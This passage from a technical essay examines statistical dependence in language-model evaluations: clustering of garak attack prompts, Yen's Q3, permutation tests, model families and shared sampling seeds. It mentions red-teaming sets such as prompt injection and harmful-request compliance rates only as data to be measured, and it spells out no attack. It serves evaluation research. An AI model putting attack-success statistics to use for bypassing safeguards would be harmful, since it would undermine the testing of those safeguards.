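That reading is doubtful because the formula in *Correcting Prompt Dependence* leaves out an exponent. *Will the Real Hopkins Statistic Please Stand Up?* (Wright, 2022) shows that the distances should be raised to the power of the number of dimensions before they are added. In Wright's example of redwood seedlings on a two-dimensional plot, the statistic is 0.71 with squared distances and 0.65 with unsquared ones, so omitting the exponent moves the value towards 0.5.

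The shape of the space can instead raise H. Wright scattered points evenly inside a circle but drew the random comparison points from the square around it. The median H was 0.75, although the points had no clusters. Embeddings of real questions occupy a small, irregular part of the available space, so an H of 0.6 or 0.7 may be weak evidence of clusters. Wright also advises using more than 100 items, but each garak set has fewer than 65.

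The results are another reason for caution. Llewellyn and colleagues say the HarmBench copyright prompts form well-separated groups, yet this set has the lowest H of all 15. GSM8K scores 0.707, although *Intent Laundering* found few near-duplicates in it. Problems can cluster by topic without being copies, and H does not show whether a model's results cluster too.

### Inferring the clusters from text and results

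Llewellyn and colleagues then build a statistical model that infers the clusters and corrects the success rate for them. The model starts with a prior for the number of clusters, S, rather than fixing it in advance. The prior is the range of values considered plausible before looking at the results. For n prompts, a program draws a number B from a binomial distribution with 50n trials and a 1% chance of success on each, and sets S to B + 1 or n, whichever is smaller. The prior centres on about half the number of prompts. For 64 prompts, most draws of S lie between 22 and 44.

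The program then groups the prompts into S clusters by agglomerative clustering. It starts with each prompt in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters until S remain. Once S is known, the grouping depends only on the prompts' text.

All prompts in a cluster share one success rate, and before the test every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Suppose a cluster has four prompts with 25 responses each, and 20 of the 100 responses are successes. The shared rate then follows a beta distribution with parameters 21 and 81, which has a mean of 21% and a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The program draws a rate for each cluster from its distribution and averages the rates, giving every cluster equal weight regardless of its size.

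Finally, the program gives each draw an importance weight proportional to the probability of the observed results under that grouping. If a grouping joins a prompt that succeeds 24 times out of 25 with one that never succeeds, a shared rate fits the results poorly and the draw gets little weight. Splitting prompts with similar rates also lowers the weight, because it adds rates that aren't needed to explain the results. The program uses the text to determine the order in which prompts merge and the results to determine how far the merging should go. The weighted average of 10,000 draws gives the corrected success rate, and their spread gives its interval.

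The team tested this on the four garak sets with two small language models, Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B, sampling 25 responses to each prompt. To check the predictions, they repeatedly fitted their model to four fifths of the prompts and predicted results on the rest. Clustering reduced the average prediction error by 4% to 73%. They report that treating every prompt as independent overstates the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

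The reductions in error are good evidence that related prompts help predict one another. But the team used human labels to spread each cluster across the five parts of the data, so most held-out prompts had relatives among the prompts used for fitting. The test therefore doesn't show how well the model would predict a new kind of attack.

The factor of 5.6 is less well supported. It implies about 11 clusters for a set of 64 prompts, or six for the set of 36. At most about 3 in 10,000 draws from the prior would have so few clusters, so a handful of draws would carry almost all the weight. The factor also depends on treating the number of clusters as equal to the effective sample size, as *FUSE* does.

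### Why the corrected intervals are narrower

Correcting for dependence should usually widen an interval, but all the corrected intervals that Llewellyn and colleagues report are narrower than the naive ones. These are their results for Mamba, including a version of the model in which every prompt has its own success rate:

| garak set | Naive interval | Separate rate for each prompt | Clustered model |
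|---|---|---|---|
| ANSI escape | 0.22–0.40 | 0.31–0.32 | 0.24–0.28 |
| Repeat | 0.54–0.65 | 0.59–0.59 | 0.56–0.60 |
| Latent injection | 0.36–0.46 | 0.40–0.41 | 0.39–0.46 |
| JavaScript | 0.02–0.06 | 0.06–0.09 | 0.04–0.05 |

The statistical model's intervals are probably narrower than the naive ones because the two methods estimate different quantities. The naive interval treats the prompts as a sample from a larger population. The model estimates the average over only the prompts or clusters it has observed, so its intervals reflect uncertainty only about their success rates and, in the clustered version, the grouping. Clustering can't be the cause, because the version in the third column has no clusters and its intervals are also narrower than the naive ones.

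In an invented example, a set has ten clusters, each with six prompts and 25 responses per prompt. Attacks never succeed in five of the clusters and succeed 60% of the time in the other five, so the average is 30%. The 150 responses per cluster determine each rate quite precisely, so the average over these ten clusters has a half-width of about 2 points. If the ten clusters are a sample from a larger population, the variation between clusters increases the half-width to about 20 points.

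The narrow interval is appropriate for a claim about this version of the scanner, as it would be for a fixed list of benchmark questions, but it is far too narrow for a claim about attacks of this type in general. A model that estimated the distribution of success rates across clusters, and drew rates for unseen clusters from it, would give wider intervals.

Some of the published intervals seem too narrow even for the observed prompts. In another version of the model, all 58 ANSI escape prompts share one rate, and the interval runs from 0.31 to 0.31. Random variation in 58 × 25 = 1,450 responses should alone give an interval of about 0.29 to 0.33, so relying on the exact widths would be unwise.

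The corrected averages also measure something different, because each cluster counts once. On the ANSI escape prompts, the naive success rates are 31% for Mamba and 21% for Pythia. The clustered model gives 26% and 24%, and a version with human-labelled clusters gives 20% and 23%, which reverses the order. Counting a cluster once is sensible if someone wrote 20 variants of a prompt only because they were easy to write. But if the number of variants reflects how often attackers use that idea, equal weights discard useful information. An evaluator should choose weights that fit the claim before looking at the results.

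### Similar words, different skills

Text checks make errors in both directions. In *Agents-as-Peers*, one check matched a question about who won the 2024 US presidential election with a benchmark question about the 2032 election. The wording is almost identical, but the benchmark question is deliberately unanswerable, so a model could easily answer the first correctly and invent a winner for the second. Another check ignored words that occurred in only one of the texts, and matched a number-sequence puzzle with "8 + 8 ÷ 2 + 2 =" because both contained 8 and 2. That fault alone raised the number of suspected duplicates from MMLU from one to 17.

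The 119 questions about Colombian municipalities give one narrow topic too much weight, but each requires a separate fact. A model that gives the right founding date for Motavita may give the wrong one for Turbo. So although the questions look like a single cluster, the results could be almost independent for models of equal overall ability.

The opposite error is to miss questions that test the same skill in different words. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, the two objects cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. A question about two tanks that hold 110 litres together, one of them 100 litres more than the other, requires the same reasoning and invites the same mistake. The texts have little in common, and even the reader in *Agents-as-Peers* would have treated them as separate questions, because the answers differ. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation* defines duplicates by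 the steps needed to solve them and tells the question-writing model to avoid them. But its automatic filter compares embeddings of the question and answer, so it may well let such pairs through.

There is limited evidence on how often similarly worded items produce similar results. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024) found a significant relationship between similar wording and similar results only on CNN/Daily Mail, a set of news articles. On ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another, the type of reasoning mattered more than the wording. Evidence from human respondents is similar. *semanticfa* (2026) compared embeddings of 50 personality questions with the answers of 874,434 people. Across the 1,225 pairs of questions, the correlation between similarity of wording and similarity of answers was 0.46. *Rethinking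 LLM Evaluation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines text similarity with the correlation between models' results on two items, because each measure misses overlaps that the other can find.

For an error bar, a false match usually does less harm than a missed one, provided the analyst groups similar items instead of deleting them. If the grouped items are unrelated, the products in Miller's formula tend to cancel and the standard error barely changes, whereas deleting the items would discard real evidence. A missed match leaves two dependent items in separate clusters, so the formula omits their correlation.

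## Finding dependence from the pattern of model answers

An analyst needs models' answers, not just the text of the items, to tell whether models pass and fail two items together. If many models have taken the same benchmark, the analyst can put the results in a table with one row per model and one column per item, writing 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Items that depend on each other should have similar columns. Comparing columns doesn't require the items' wording or a record of their origin, so in principle it can link the bat-and-ball puzzle to the question about the two tanks.

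### Why raw correlations prove little

Correlation is the simplest way to compare two columns, but it can be large just because models differ in ability, which is a harmless source of dependence. Suppose half the models are strong and have a 90% chance of passing each item, while the other half are weak and have a 30% chance. Within each half, passing item 7 doesn't change a model's chance of passing item 8. Over the whole table, 60% of models pass each item, so 36% would pass both if the columns were independent. The expected share is 45%, the average of 0.9² and 0.3², and the correlation is (0.45 − 0.36)/0.24, or about 0.38.

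None of this correlation is local dependence, and its size depends on which models are tested. If the analyst dropped the weak models, the correlation would fall to zero, even though the items would be the same.

### Item response theory and Yen's Q3

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, predicts each result from the ability of the test-taker and the properties of the item. In the version that *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* uses, a language model with ability θ answers an item correctly with probability

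P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp[−a(θ − b)])

The difficulty b is the ability at which this probability is halfway between c and 1. The discrimination a sets how steeply the probability rises with ability, and c is the chance that even a very weak model gets the item right, for example by guessing. With a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.25, a model with ability 0 has a 62.5% chance and a model with ability 2 has a 91% chance. Software estimates the abilities and item properties from the whole table, assuming local independence (no local dependence between items).

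Yen's Q3, which the psychometrician Wendy Yen introduced in 1984, checks that assumption one pair of items at a time. The analyst fits the formula and subtracts the predicted probability from each actual result. What remains is the residual. If the predicted probability is 0.9, a pass leaves a residual of 0.1 and a failure leaves −0.9. Q3 is the ordinary correlation between the residuals on two items, j and k, across all models:

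Q3 = Σ (dᵢⱼ − d̄ⱼ)(dᵢₖ − d̄ₖ) / √[ Σ (dᵢⱼ − d̄ⱼ)² × Σ (dᵢₖ − d̄ₖ)² ]

Here dᵢⱼ is model i's residual on item j, d̄ⱼ is the average residual on that item, and each sum runs over the models.

If items are independent, Q3 should be slightly below zero. The software fits each model's ability to its results, so the model's residuals roughly cancel over the test, and a positive residual on one item goes with slightly negative ones on the others. If the residuals on L items cancel exactly, their sum has no variance, so the design effect, 1 + (L − 1)ρ, must be zero and the average correlation ρ must be −1/(L − 1). That is −0.11 for a test of ten items and −0.01 for 100. The adjusted Q3 corrects for this by subtracting the average Q3 over all pairs from each pair's Q3.

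### One pair worked by hand

Suppose ten models take a 100-item test in which items 7 and 8 require the same obscure fact. For these two items, the fitted formula gives two strong models a 0.9 chance of answering each item correctly, six middling models a 0.5 chance and two weak models a 0.1 chance.

| Models | Predicted chance | Item 7 | Item 8 | Residuals | Product for each model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
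| 2 strong | 0.9 | right | right | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 2 middling | 0.5 | right | right | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 middling | 0.5 | right | wrong | 0.5 and −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 1 middling | 0.5 | wrong | right | −0.5 and 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 2 middling | 0.5 | wrong | wrong | −0.5 and −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 weak | 0.1 | wrong | wrong | −0.1 and −0.1 | 0.01 |

The residuals on each item average zero, so no further subtraction is needed. The ten products add up to 0.54 and the squared residuals add up to 1.54 for each item, so Q3 is 0.54/1.54, or 0.35. The adjusted value is about 0.36 if the other pairs average −0.01.

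The raw correlation between the two columns is 0.60, whereas ability alone would have produced about 0.26. The strong and weak models contribute almost nothing to Q3 because their answers matched the formula's predictions. Nearly all the evidence comes from the six models that could plausibly have answered either right or wrong.

Ten models are far too few to give a reliable result. When two items are independent, their correlation across n test-takers has a standard error of about 1/√n, which is 0.32 for ten models, so a Q3 of 0.35 could easily arise by chance.

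### The disputed threshold

Analysts often flag a pair of items when its Q3 exceeds 0.2. *An item response theory evaluation of the Light and Spectroscopy Concept Inventory* (2017), a study of a physics test, takes this rule from Yen and Fitzpatrick and applies it to negative values too. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) also uses 0.2, but notes that earlier work used a wide range of thresholds.

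No single cutoff suits every table. With 25 test-takers, the standard error is 0.20, so independent items will often exceed 0.20 by chance. With 3,747, as in one of the benchmark studies below, 0.20 is about 12 standard errors from zero, and even a much smaller value would be hard to attribute to chance. Whether such a small value matters depends on how many items share it.

Someone also needs to read the items in a flagged pair. In the physics test, one pair had a Q3 of 0.51 because the second question built on the answer to the first. The researchers merged each such pair into a single item with partial credit. The quantum computing test had one pair at 0.24 and another at −0.23, and its developers were not worried about the negative one. A negative Q3 means that test-takers who do better than predicted on one item tend to do worse than predicted on the other, so the items are unlikely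 to be duplicates.

Low Q3 values do not prove that items are independent. *The Course Difficulty Analysis Cookbook* (2025) describes Q3 as a necessary but insufficient check. For example, three items can be dependent as a group even though every pair looks unrelated.

### Q3 on five language model benchmarks

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* calculated Q3 from the results of thousands of models on the Hugging Face Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. The two columns on the right use the adjusted Q3.

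| Benchmark | Items | Models | Mean Q3 | Pairs above 0.20 | Pairs above 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,306 | 3,775 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| WinoGrande | 1,045 | 4,680 | 0.007 | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| HellaSwag | 5,600 | 3,467 | 0.004 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| ARC | 839 | 3,747 | 0.011 | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 627 | 4,635 | 0.011 | 2.1% | 0.6% |

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* concludes that local independence holds reasonably well for each benchmark as a whole. GSM8K has a low share of dependent item pairs, which fits the finding that few of its problems are near-duplicates. The share is ten times as large for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

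These shares may be too low. The study first removed items that more than 95% of models passed, and items whose results hardly correlated with the total score. The second filter tends to keep items that fit a single ability. The study also fitted the formula separately to subsets of roughly 100 items, because fitting a whole benchmark at once would have taken too much computation. If the Q3 figures cover only pairs from the same subset, they leave out about 88% of the pairs in ARC and 98% of those in HellaSwag, including any variants of one template that landed in different subsets.

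A more basic limit is that Q3 ignores shared difficulty. Item response theory gives every item its own difficulty, so if all ten variants of a template are equally hard, the formula predicts the common failures and leaves no residual. But shared difficulty is part of the ρ in the design effect for a single model's score. Q3 detects when some models do better on a template than their ability predicts and others do worse. This kind of dependence matters when an analyst compares two models item by item, because difficulty cancels when one model's score on an item is subtracted from the other's. If a benchmark has low Q3 values, the analyst may therefore need only a small correction for such a comparison but still need a large one for any single model's score.

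### A simulated reference

An analyst can simulate how large Q3 gets when there is no dependence, instead of borrowing a threshold. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri et al., 2026) does this for rubrics, which are lists of criteria for judging open-ended answers. The test-takers are 48 responses to the same prompt, and the items are the criteria. A language model judges whether each response meets each criterion.

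They also change how Q3 is calculated. The usual version estimates ability from all the items, including the two under test. The leave-pair-out version estimates each response's quality only from the other criteria. This stops the two results from influencing the prediction they are supposed to test, but it leaves fewer criteria for estimating quality. If the estimate for a response is too low, both residuals tend to be too high, which creates a positive correlation between independent criteria.

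The simulation accounts for this error. For each prompt, the team generates ten artificial tables from the fitted formula, so that local independence holds exactly in them, and processes each one the same way as the real table. It then sets the threshold so that 5% of the simulated pairs cross it in one direction or the other.

Across the four datasets, the real Q3 values averaged 0.045 and the simulated values averaged 0.061. The real average was lower in every dataset, so 0.045 is not by itself evidence of weak dependence. However, about 5.9% of real pairs crossed the threshold on the positive side and 8.1% on the negative side, a total of 14%, compared with the 5% expected from the simulation. Some criteria clearly depend on each other, but the positive and negative cases partly cancel in the average.

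Yazdani and colleagues also grouped the pairs by how similar their wording was. Among the most similar pairs, 18.5% had a high positive Q3, against 11.2% in the simulation. Among the least similar, the rate was 3.7% in both. This is fairly good evidence that similar wording can predict dependent results, but the 18.5% alone would overstate the effect, since the rate was also higher for similar pairs in the simulation. The results come from a language model judging criteria, so they may not apply to benchmark questions with fixed answers.

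### Shuffling the scores

An earlier method uses no theory of ability. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem and three colleagues at Microsoft applied permutation tests to four benchmarks, with between 8 and 14 models and roughly 1,000 to 1,200 prompts for each. They measured how similarly the models performed on every pair of prompts, then repeatedly shuffled each model's scores among the prompts at random and measured again. Shuffling keeps each model's average score the same but breaks the link between a score and its prompt. If the real scores show more similarity than nearly all the shuffled versions, they were not distributed randomly across the prompts.

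The results depended on the statistic. On ANLI and CommonsenseQA, the most similar 5% of pairs were more alike than in almost all the shuffled tables (p was about 0.001). On HellaSwag, the same comparison was not significant (p = 0.85 to 0.88), although a comparison at the 75th percentile was. The average similarity was significant by one measure but not by the other two (p = 0.52 to 0.60).

At least one of those null results, the one for average Hamming similarity, was inevitable. Hamming similarity is the share of models that have the same result on both prompts. Its average over all pairs of prompts depends only on how many prompts each model passed, and the shuffle doesn't change those counts.

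Also, the significant results show only that prompts are not interchangeable, which is a weaker claim than local dependence. The shuffle removes differences in difficulty. In the real table, most models pass the easy prompts and fail the hard ones, so prompts of similar difficulty have similar results. After the shuffle, all prompts are about equally hard. A benchmark with perfect local independence would therefore produce a significant result too if its items varied in difficulty. A stricter shuffle would also preserve the number of models that pass each prompt.

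Ailem and colleagues showed that the weighting of prompts can matter. When they grouped prompts by model performance and weighted them accordingly, some models moved by as many as five places in the ranking. Under 100,000 random weightings, the top two models on ANLI switched places about half the time, while reversals almost never happened on the CNN/Daily Mail news summaries. A lead that disappears when the prompt weights change slightly is weak evidence that one model is better.

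Later studies improved on this test by estimating each item's difficulty and using thousands of models. *AI Cartography* analysed more than 4,000 models on six leaderboard benchmarks. For each pair of items in repeated random subsets, it calculated a modification index, which estimates how much the statistical model's fit would improve if that pair were allowed its own residual correlation. Some pairs stayed linked under every theory of ability in the study.

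### Effective dimensionality

The same kind of table can answer a broader question: how many different things does a set of scores measure? Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, use a quantity called effective dimensionality. They start from a table of scores and subtract the average of each item or benchmark, which removes differences in difficulty. They then split the remaining variation between models into components that are uncorrelated with one another. If vᵢ is the variance of component i, the effective dimensionality is

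ED = (Σ vᵢ)² / Σ vᵢ²

The effective number of components is 1 when one component carries all the variance and K when K components carry equal amounts. If two components carry 90% and 10% of the variance, the effective number is 1/(0.9² + 0.1²), or about 1.2.

Sha and Zhao applied the formula to the average scores of 4,576 models on the six benchmarks in the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The effective dimensionality was 1.7 out of a possible 6, and the first component accounted for 75.6% of the variance. Scores on BBH and MMLU-Pro had a correlation of 0.96, so the leaderboard's overall average counts nearly the same information twice.

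Such redundancy can change rankings. Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026), in *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, collected scores for 51 models on 12 benchmarks of spatial and robotic reasoning. Two pairs of benchmarks ranked the models almost identically. When they merged each pair into one score, 22 of the 51 models moved by three or more places in the ranking by overall average. The correlation between benchmarks averaged 0.49 and fell to 0.25 after they removed the effect of general ability, which they measured with nine other benchmarks.

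But redundancy between scores is different from sampling error. Suppose two benchmarks each have 1,000 unrelated items and measure the same ability. Their scores will be almost perfectly correlated across models, and their effective dimensionality will be close to 1. Each score is still based on 1,000 independent items, and the average of the two is based on 2,000. The second benchmark therefore makes the estimate of the models' common ability more precise, even though it adds no new kind of information about them. Dividing the number of items by anything derived from the effective dimensionality would be a mistake.

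Low dimensionality doesn't guarantee accurate error bars either. The 14 subject scores in MMLU-Pro have an effective dimensionality of 1.1, so they rank models in almost the same order. Yet for one pair of neighbouring models, differences between subjects produced the design effect of 31.5 described earlier. Subject differences that hardly matter across a wide range of models can still determine the result when comparing two that are nearly equal.

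The number also depends on which models are in the table. Within a selected group of 188 models, scores on MATH (competition problems) and MuSR (multistep reasoning) had a correlation of −0.64. Across all 4,576 models, the correlation was about 0.5, because larger models tend to do better on both. Chance variation also inflates the number when the table contains right-or-wrong results for individual items. Sha and Zhao calculated 28.9 dimensions for the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, but only eight or nine components stood out from those in randomly shuffled data. They therefore recommend the measure as a quick screen and treat its value as an upper bound.

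### Half a million pairs

A benchmark with 1,000 items has 499,500 pairs. Testing each pair for dependence at the 5% level will flag about 25,000 of them even if all the items are independent. In the earlier example of 100 templates with ten items each, only 4,500 pairs share a template. A test that caught all of these would also wrongly flag about 24,750 other pairs, so only about 15% of its flags would be correct. Each item would have about 50 false links, so an analyst who clustered all linked items together would probably end up with a single cluster.

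The usual remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of pairs, so that a pair needs a p-value below about one in ten million. With 3,747 models, a Q3 of about 0.09 is enough to flag a pair. With 100 models, Q3 must be about 0.5, so the test will miss most of the weaker dependence. A milder correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged pairs, finds more of the real links but leaves some false ones.

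It is better to start with a hypothesis about which items belong together. Source records or the text checks described earlier can supply the groups. The analyst can then check whether the average Q3 is higher within groups than between them, which takes one test instead of half a million. This works even when no individual pair stands out, but it cannot find links that nobody suspected.

### Models with a common origin

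All these calculations treat the models as independent test-takers, but developers made many leaderboard models by retraining, merging or compressing a few base models. *AI Cartography* also describes this problem as pseudoreplication. The more than 8,400 evaluations in *BenchScope* cover only about 700 model families.

The effect on Q3 can be large. Suppose 1,000 models each have a 90% chance of passing on each of two unrelated items, but 100 of them are near-copies of one base model that happens to fail both. Those 100 will fail both items too, and Q3 will be about 0.47 even if the other 900 behave independently. The naive standard error is 0.03, so the result looks conclusive, but it reflects chance failures by one base model.

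Known family trees don't show every connection between models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer on questions that both get wrong, using 349 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 from HELM, another public evaluation. Two related Llama models agreed on 97% of such questions in HELM, as one might expect. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 agreed on 99.87%, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them. The questions that both missed made up about 22% of the total, too many for the agreement to be a coincidence.

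More accurate models also agreed more often when wrong. They may have learned similar mistakes from similar data. Errors in the answer key could have the same effect, because good models would then agree on a correct answer that the benchmark marks as wrong. In either case, adding more of the best models to a table provides less new evidence than adding the same number of independent models would.

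An analyst can reduce the problem by keeping one model from each known family, or by resampling whole families when estimating the uncertainty of Q3. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* took a related precaution for its ability estimates by leaving out all 321 Mixtral-family models when fitting the formula for ARC, then testing the formula on them. The estimates remained about as accurate. This is reassuring about the difficulty values, but it doesn't test whether the same item pairs would be flagged without the related models.

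### A missing second ability

Q3 can also be high because the analyst has assumed too few abilities. Suppose a test has 50 algebra questions and 50 geography questions, and the analyst fits a single ability. A model that is good at algebra and poor at geography will do better than predicted on most algebra questions and worse than predicted on most geography questions. Pairs of algebra questions will then tend to have a positive Q3, even if each question is original and provides separate evidence about the model's algebra.

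Of the five benchmarks above, TruthfulQA has the largest share of high Q3 values and the worst overall fit to a single ability, while GSM8K has the smallest share and the best fit. This pattern suggests that part of the apparent dependence in TruthfulQA may come from an ability that the formula leaves out. However, the two measures draw on much the same information, so they don't confirm each other.

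The natural response is to allow for more abilities. *AI Cartography* compared six arrangements, from one general ability to a general ability plus a specific one for each benchmark. The last fitted well, but certain pairs of items still had correlated residuals. One of the clearest discrepancies was between items from MuSR and IFEval, a test of following instructions. The researchers suspect that training which helps with one may hurt the other, which would be another missing dimension. When they assigned items to benchmarks at random, the more flexible arrangements still fitted well, so a good fit is weak evidence that an arrangement is the right one.

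Statistical analysis can't sharply separate a second ability from a shared template. If ten items require a narrow skill that only some models have, the residuals will look the same as if the items were copies with different numbers. Leaked items can produce this pattern too, because a model that has seen them will pass them as a group. To tell these cases apart, the analyst has to read the items and trace their sources. The right correction then depends on the claim. If algebra is half of what the test is meant to measure, the 50 algebra questions count as 50 pieces of evidence about it, unless they all come from one template, in which case they count as closer to one.

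## Shared random seeds and runs that are not separate

The tables of results so far have had one answer per model and item. Evaluators also collect many answers from one model to the same item, to average out chance or to see whether repeated attempts succeed. These runs are separate only if each makes new random draws and starts with nothing left over from earlier runs.

### How a seed determines the text

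The seed determines the random numbers that the software uses to choose each token. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), the software adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total.

Suppose a model gives the answer letter B a probability of 0.6 and C a probability of 0.4. The logarithms are −0.51 and −0.92. The software adds a random number to each and picks the letter with the larger total. If the seed produces 0.2 for B and 0.9 for C, the totals are −0.31 and −0.02, so the software picks C. Another run with the same prompt, temperature and seed has the same totals, so it also picks C and continues from the same text. A hundred such runs would all produce the same output, whereas about 60 of 100 runs with new seeds would pick B.

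The small arithmetic differences described earlier can keep the runs from being exact copies. Hydari and Iqbal explain that the software may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, which alters the rounding. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that such effects hardly change probabilities close to 0 or 1 but matter for those between 0.2 and 0.8. In the example above, the two totals are about 0.3 apart, so a tiny shift would still leave C ahead. But a long response involves hundreds of choices, some nearly tied, and one changed token can change every token after it.

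### Counting distinct responses

The simplest check is to count the distinct prompts and distinct responses for each request, then divide the number of distinct responses by the number of runs. If every run uses the same prompt, any real variation has to come from sampling. A ratio close to 1 suggests separate draws, and a ratio close to 0 suggests copies. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found copied runs in their own pipeline for *Depth, Not Breadth*, a study of repeated attempts. After the problem was fixed, the median ratio per request in their main results was between 0.97 and 1.00.

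Here are four invented logs, each with 100 runs of a single prompt:

| Log | Seeds | Distinct responses | Ratio | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | one for all runs | 3 | 0.03 | one text 97 times, a second twice, a third once |
| B | new for each run | 98 | 0.98 | almost every text different |
| C | new for each run | 20 | 0.20 | 81 identical refusals and 19 other texts |
| D | one for all runs | 97 | 0.97 | the same opening, with small differences later |

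If the model complies with this prompt in 30% of separate runs, a log like B should contain about 30 successes. Log A will contain close to 100 or close to 0, depending on the seed, and the naive error bar will be very narrow either way. The ratio correctly distinguishes these two logs, but it is misleading for the other two.

Log C has a low ratio although its runs are separate. Many models and filters refuse with a standard sentence, so a working system should produce identical refusals. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise treating a low ratio as a warning rather than an error. The tester can check the recorded seeds and leave out the standard refusals, which gives 19 distinct texts in 19 runs.

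Log D has a high ratio even though its 97 texts reflect only one decision about whether to comply. Every run used the same random numbers, which led the model to comply in the first sentence, and rounding changed only a few words later on.

The success labels don't settle the matter either. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small models at four temperatures with five seeds each, and another model labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. At temperature 1.0, between 76% and 87% of the requests received the same label under all five seeds, so separate runs often agree. At temperature zero, where the seed has no effect, 5% to 12% of requests still changed label. Some of these changes came from the labelling: for one model, the judge's own inconsistency explains at least 9 of 81. Agreement is therefore weak evidence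 of copying, and disagreement is weak evidence of separate draws. (The chance of compliance also differs between requests, which affects how many trials a whole set of attempts contains.)

A better check is to run several seeds several times each. If results agree much more often within a seed than between seeds, runs that share a seed form a cluster, and repeating a seed adds little new information.

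### Sixteen runs that count as one or two

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, tested four sizes of a reasoning model on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, using 16 fixed seeds and 16 runs per seed. The smallest model averaged 18.3% over 16 runs under one seed and 36.7% under another. They conclude that scores are extremely sensitive to the seed.

A simpler explanation for the results is that the 16 runs under one seed were largely copies of one another. The team also ran each model 64 times without setting a seed, and those scores show how much a single run varies. The figures below are standard deviations in percentage points, calculated from the published scores.

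| Model size (parameters) | Single runs, no fixed seed | Expected for averages of 16 separate runs | Observed for averages of 16 runs under one seed | Separate runs with the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 5.9 | 1.5 | 4.8 | 1.5 |
| 7 billion | 6.6 | 1.6 | 5.9 | 1.3 |
| 14 billion | 5.2 | 1.3 | 4.7 | 1.2 |
| 32 billion | 5.3 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 5 |

For the three smaller models, averaging 16 runs under one seed was hardly better than running the model once. The last column is rough because it rests on only 16 seeds, but it is precise enough to rule out values near 16. The seeds need not have any special influence on the score to produce this result. Under each seed the model had, in effect, only one or two tries at 30 problems, and scores on so few tries vary a lot.

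The 14-billion-parameter model behaved like log D. In 44 of 48 combinations of seed and benchmark, its average still changed between the eighth run and the sixteenth, so the runs were not exact copies, but on AIME24 they added almost no precision.

Zhu and colleagues rightly recommend a new seed for every run, but leaving the seed unset may not provide one. As a baseline, they repeated their 64-run averages without a fixed seed. If the runs were separate, two such averages should typically differ by about a point on the AIME problems and match to one decimal place about once in 25 cases. Four of the eight pairs from AIME24 and its 2025 successor matched exactly. The repeat probably reused many of the same random numbers, perhaps because of a default seed elsewhere in the software. A tester should therefore record the seed each run actually used.

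### One seed for many items

A seed can also link different items. If an evaluator gives every question in a run the same seed, the sampler uses the same random numbers for all of them. Numbers that favour the letter B at the first step will favour it in every question the model answers at that step, so a lucky seed might raise the whole score.

To test for this, the evaluator runs every item once under each of several seeds and puts the results in a table. Here is an invented one with six items and four seeds, with 1 for a pass:

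| Item | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 100% | 67% | 17% | 17% |

The evaluator measures the variance of the four averages, then shuffles the results within each row and measures it again. Shuffling breaks the link between a result and its seed but keeps the number of passes for each item, so differences in difficulty can't cause a false alarm. If the real averages vary more than those in nearly all the shuffled tables, some seeds helped or hurt many items at once.

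The variance of the averages is 0.125 in this table and 0.035 on average after shuffling. Of the 9,216 ways to arrange the results within the rows, 96 give averages that vary at least as much as the real ones, so p is about 0.01. A larger table has too many arrangements to list, but a few thousand random shuffles are enough to estimate p.

Cochran's Q, a test from 1950 for comparing percentages in matched samples, uses the same comparison. With k seeds, it equals

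Q = (k − 1) × (variance of the seed averages) / (mean variance after shuffling)

Without a seed effect, Q averages k − 1. Here Q is 3 × 3.6 = 10.8 instead of about 3. The chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom gives p = 0.013, close to the exact result. Items that pass under every seed or fail under every seed don't affect Q, so a benchmark that a model almost always passes provides little information about seed effects.

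If the test finds an effect, the seeds are clusters too, and adding items won't average the effect away. The evaluator needs more seeds or, better, a new seed for every item and run.

The test can miss a seed effect that raises results on some items and lowers them on others. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that a model gets right or wrong together. Ali found no such groups in 12 sets of runs with a separate seed for every answer, but found clear ones when all questions in a run shared a seed. These groups corresponded to the letter of the correct answer. A seed that favours B helps on questions where B is correct and hurts on the others, so the total score may hardly change. Ali notes that comparing questions can reveal a shared seed when the number of correct answers per run does not.

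If the effects cancel in the average, the error bar on the average needs no correction for them, but an analysis of which questions a model fails together would be wrong. An evaluator can apply the shuffle test to the share of B answers as well as to the share of correct answers.

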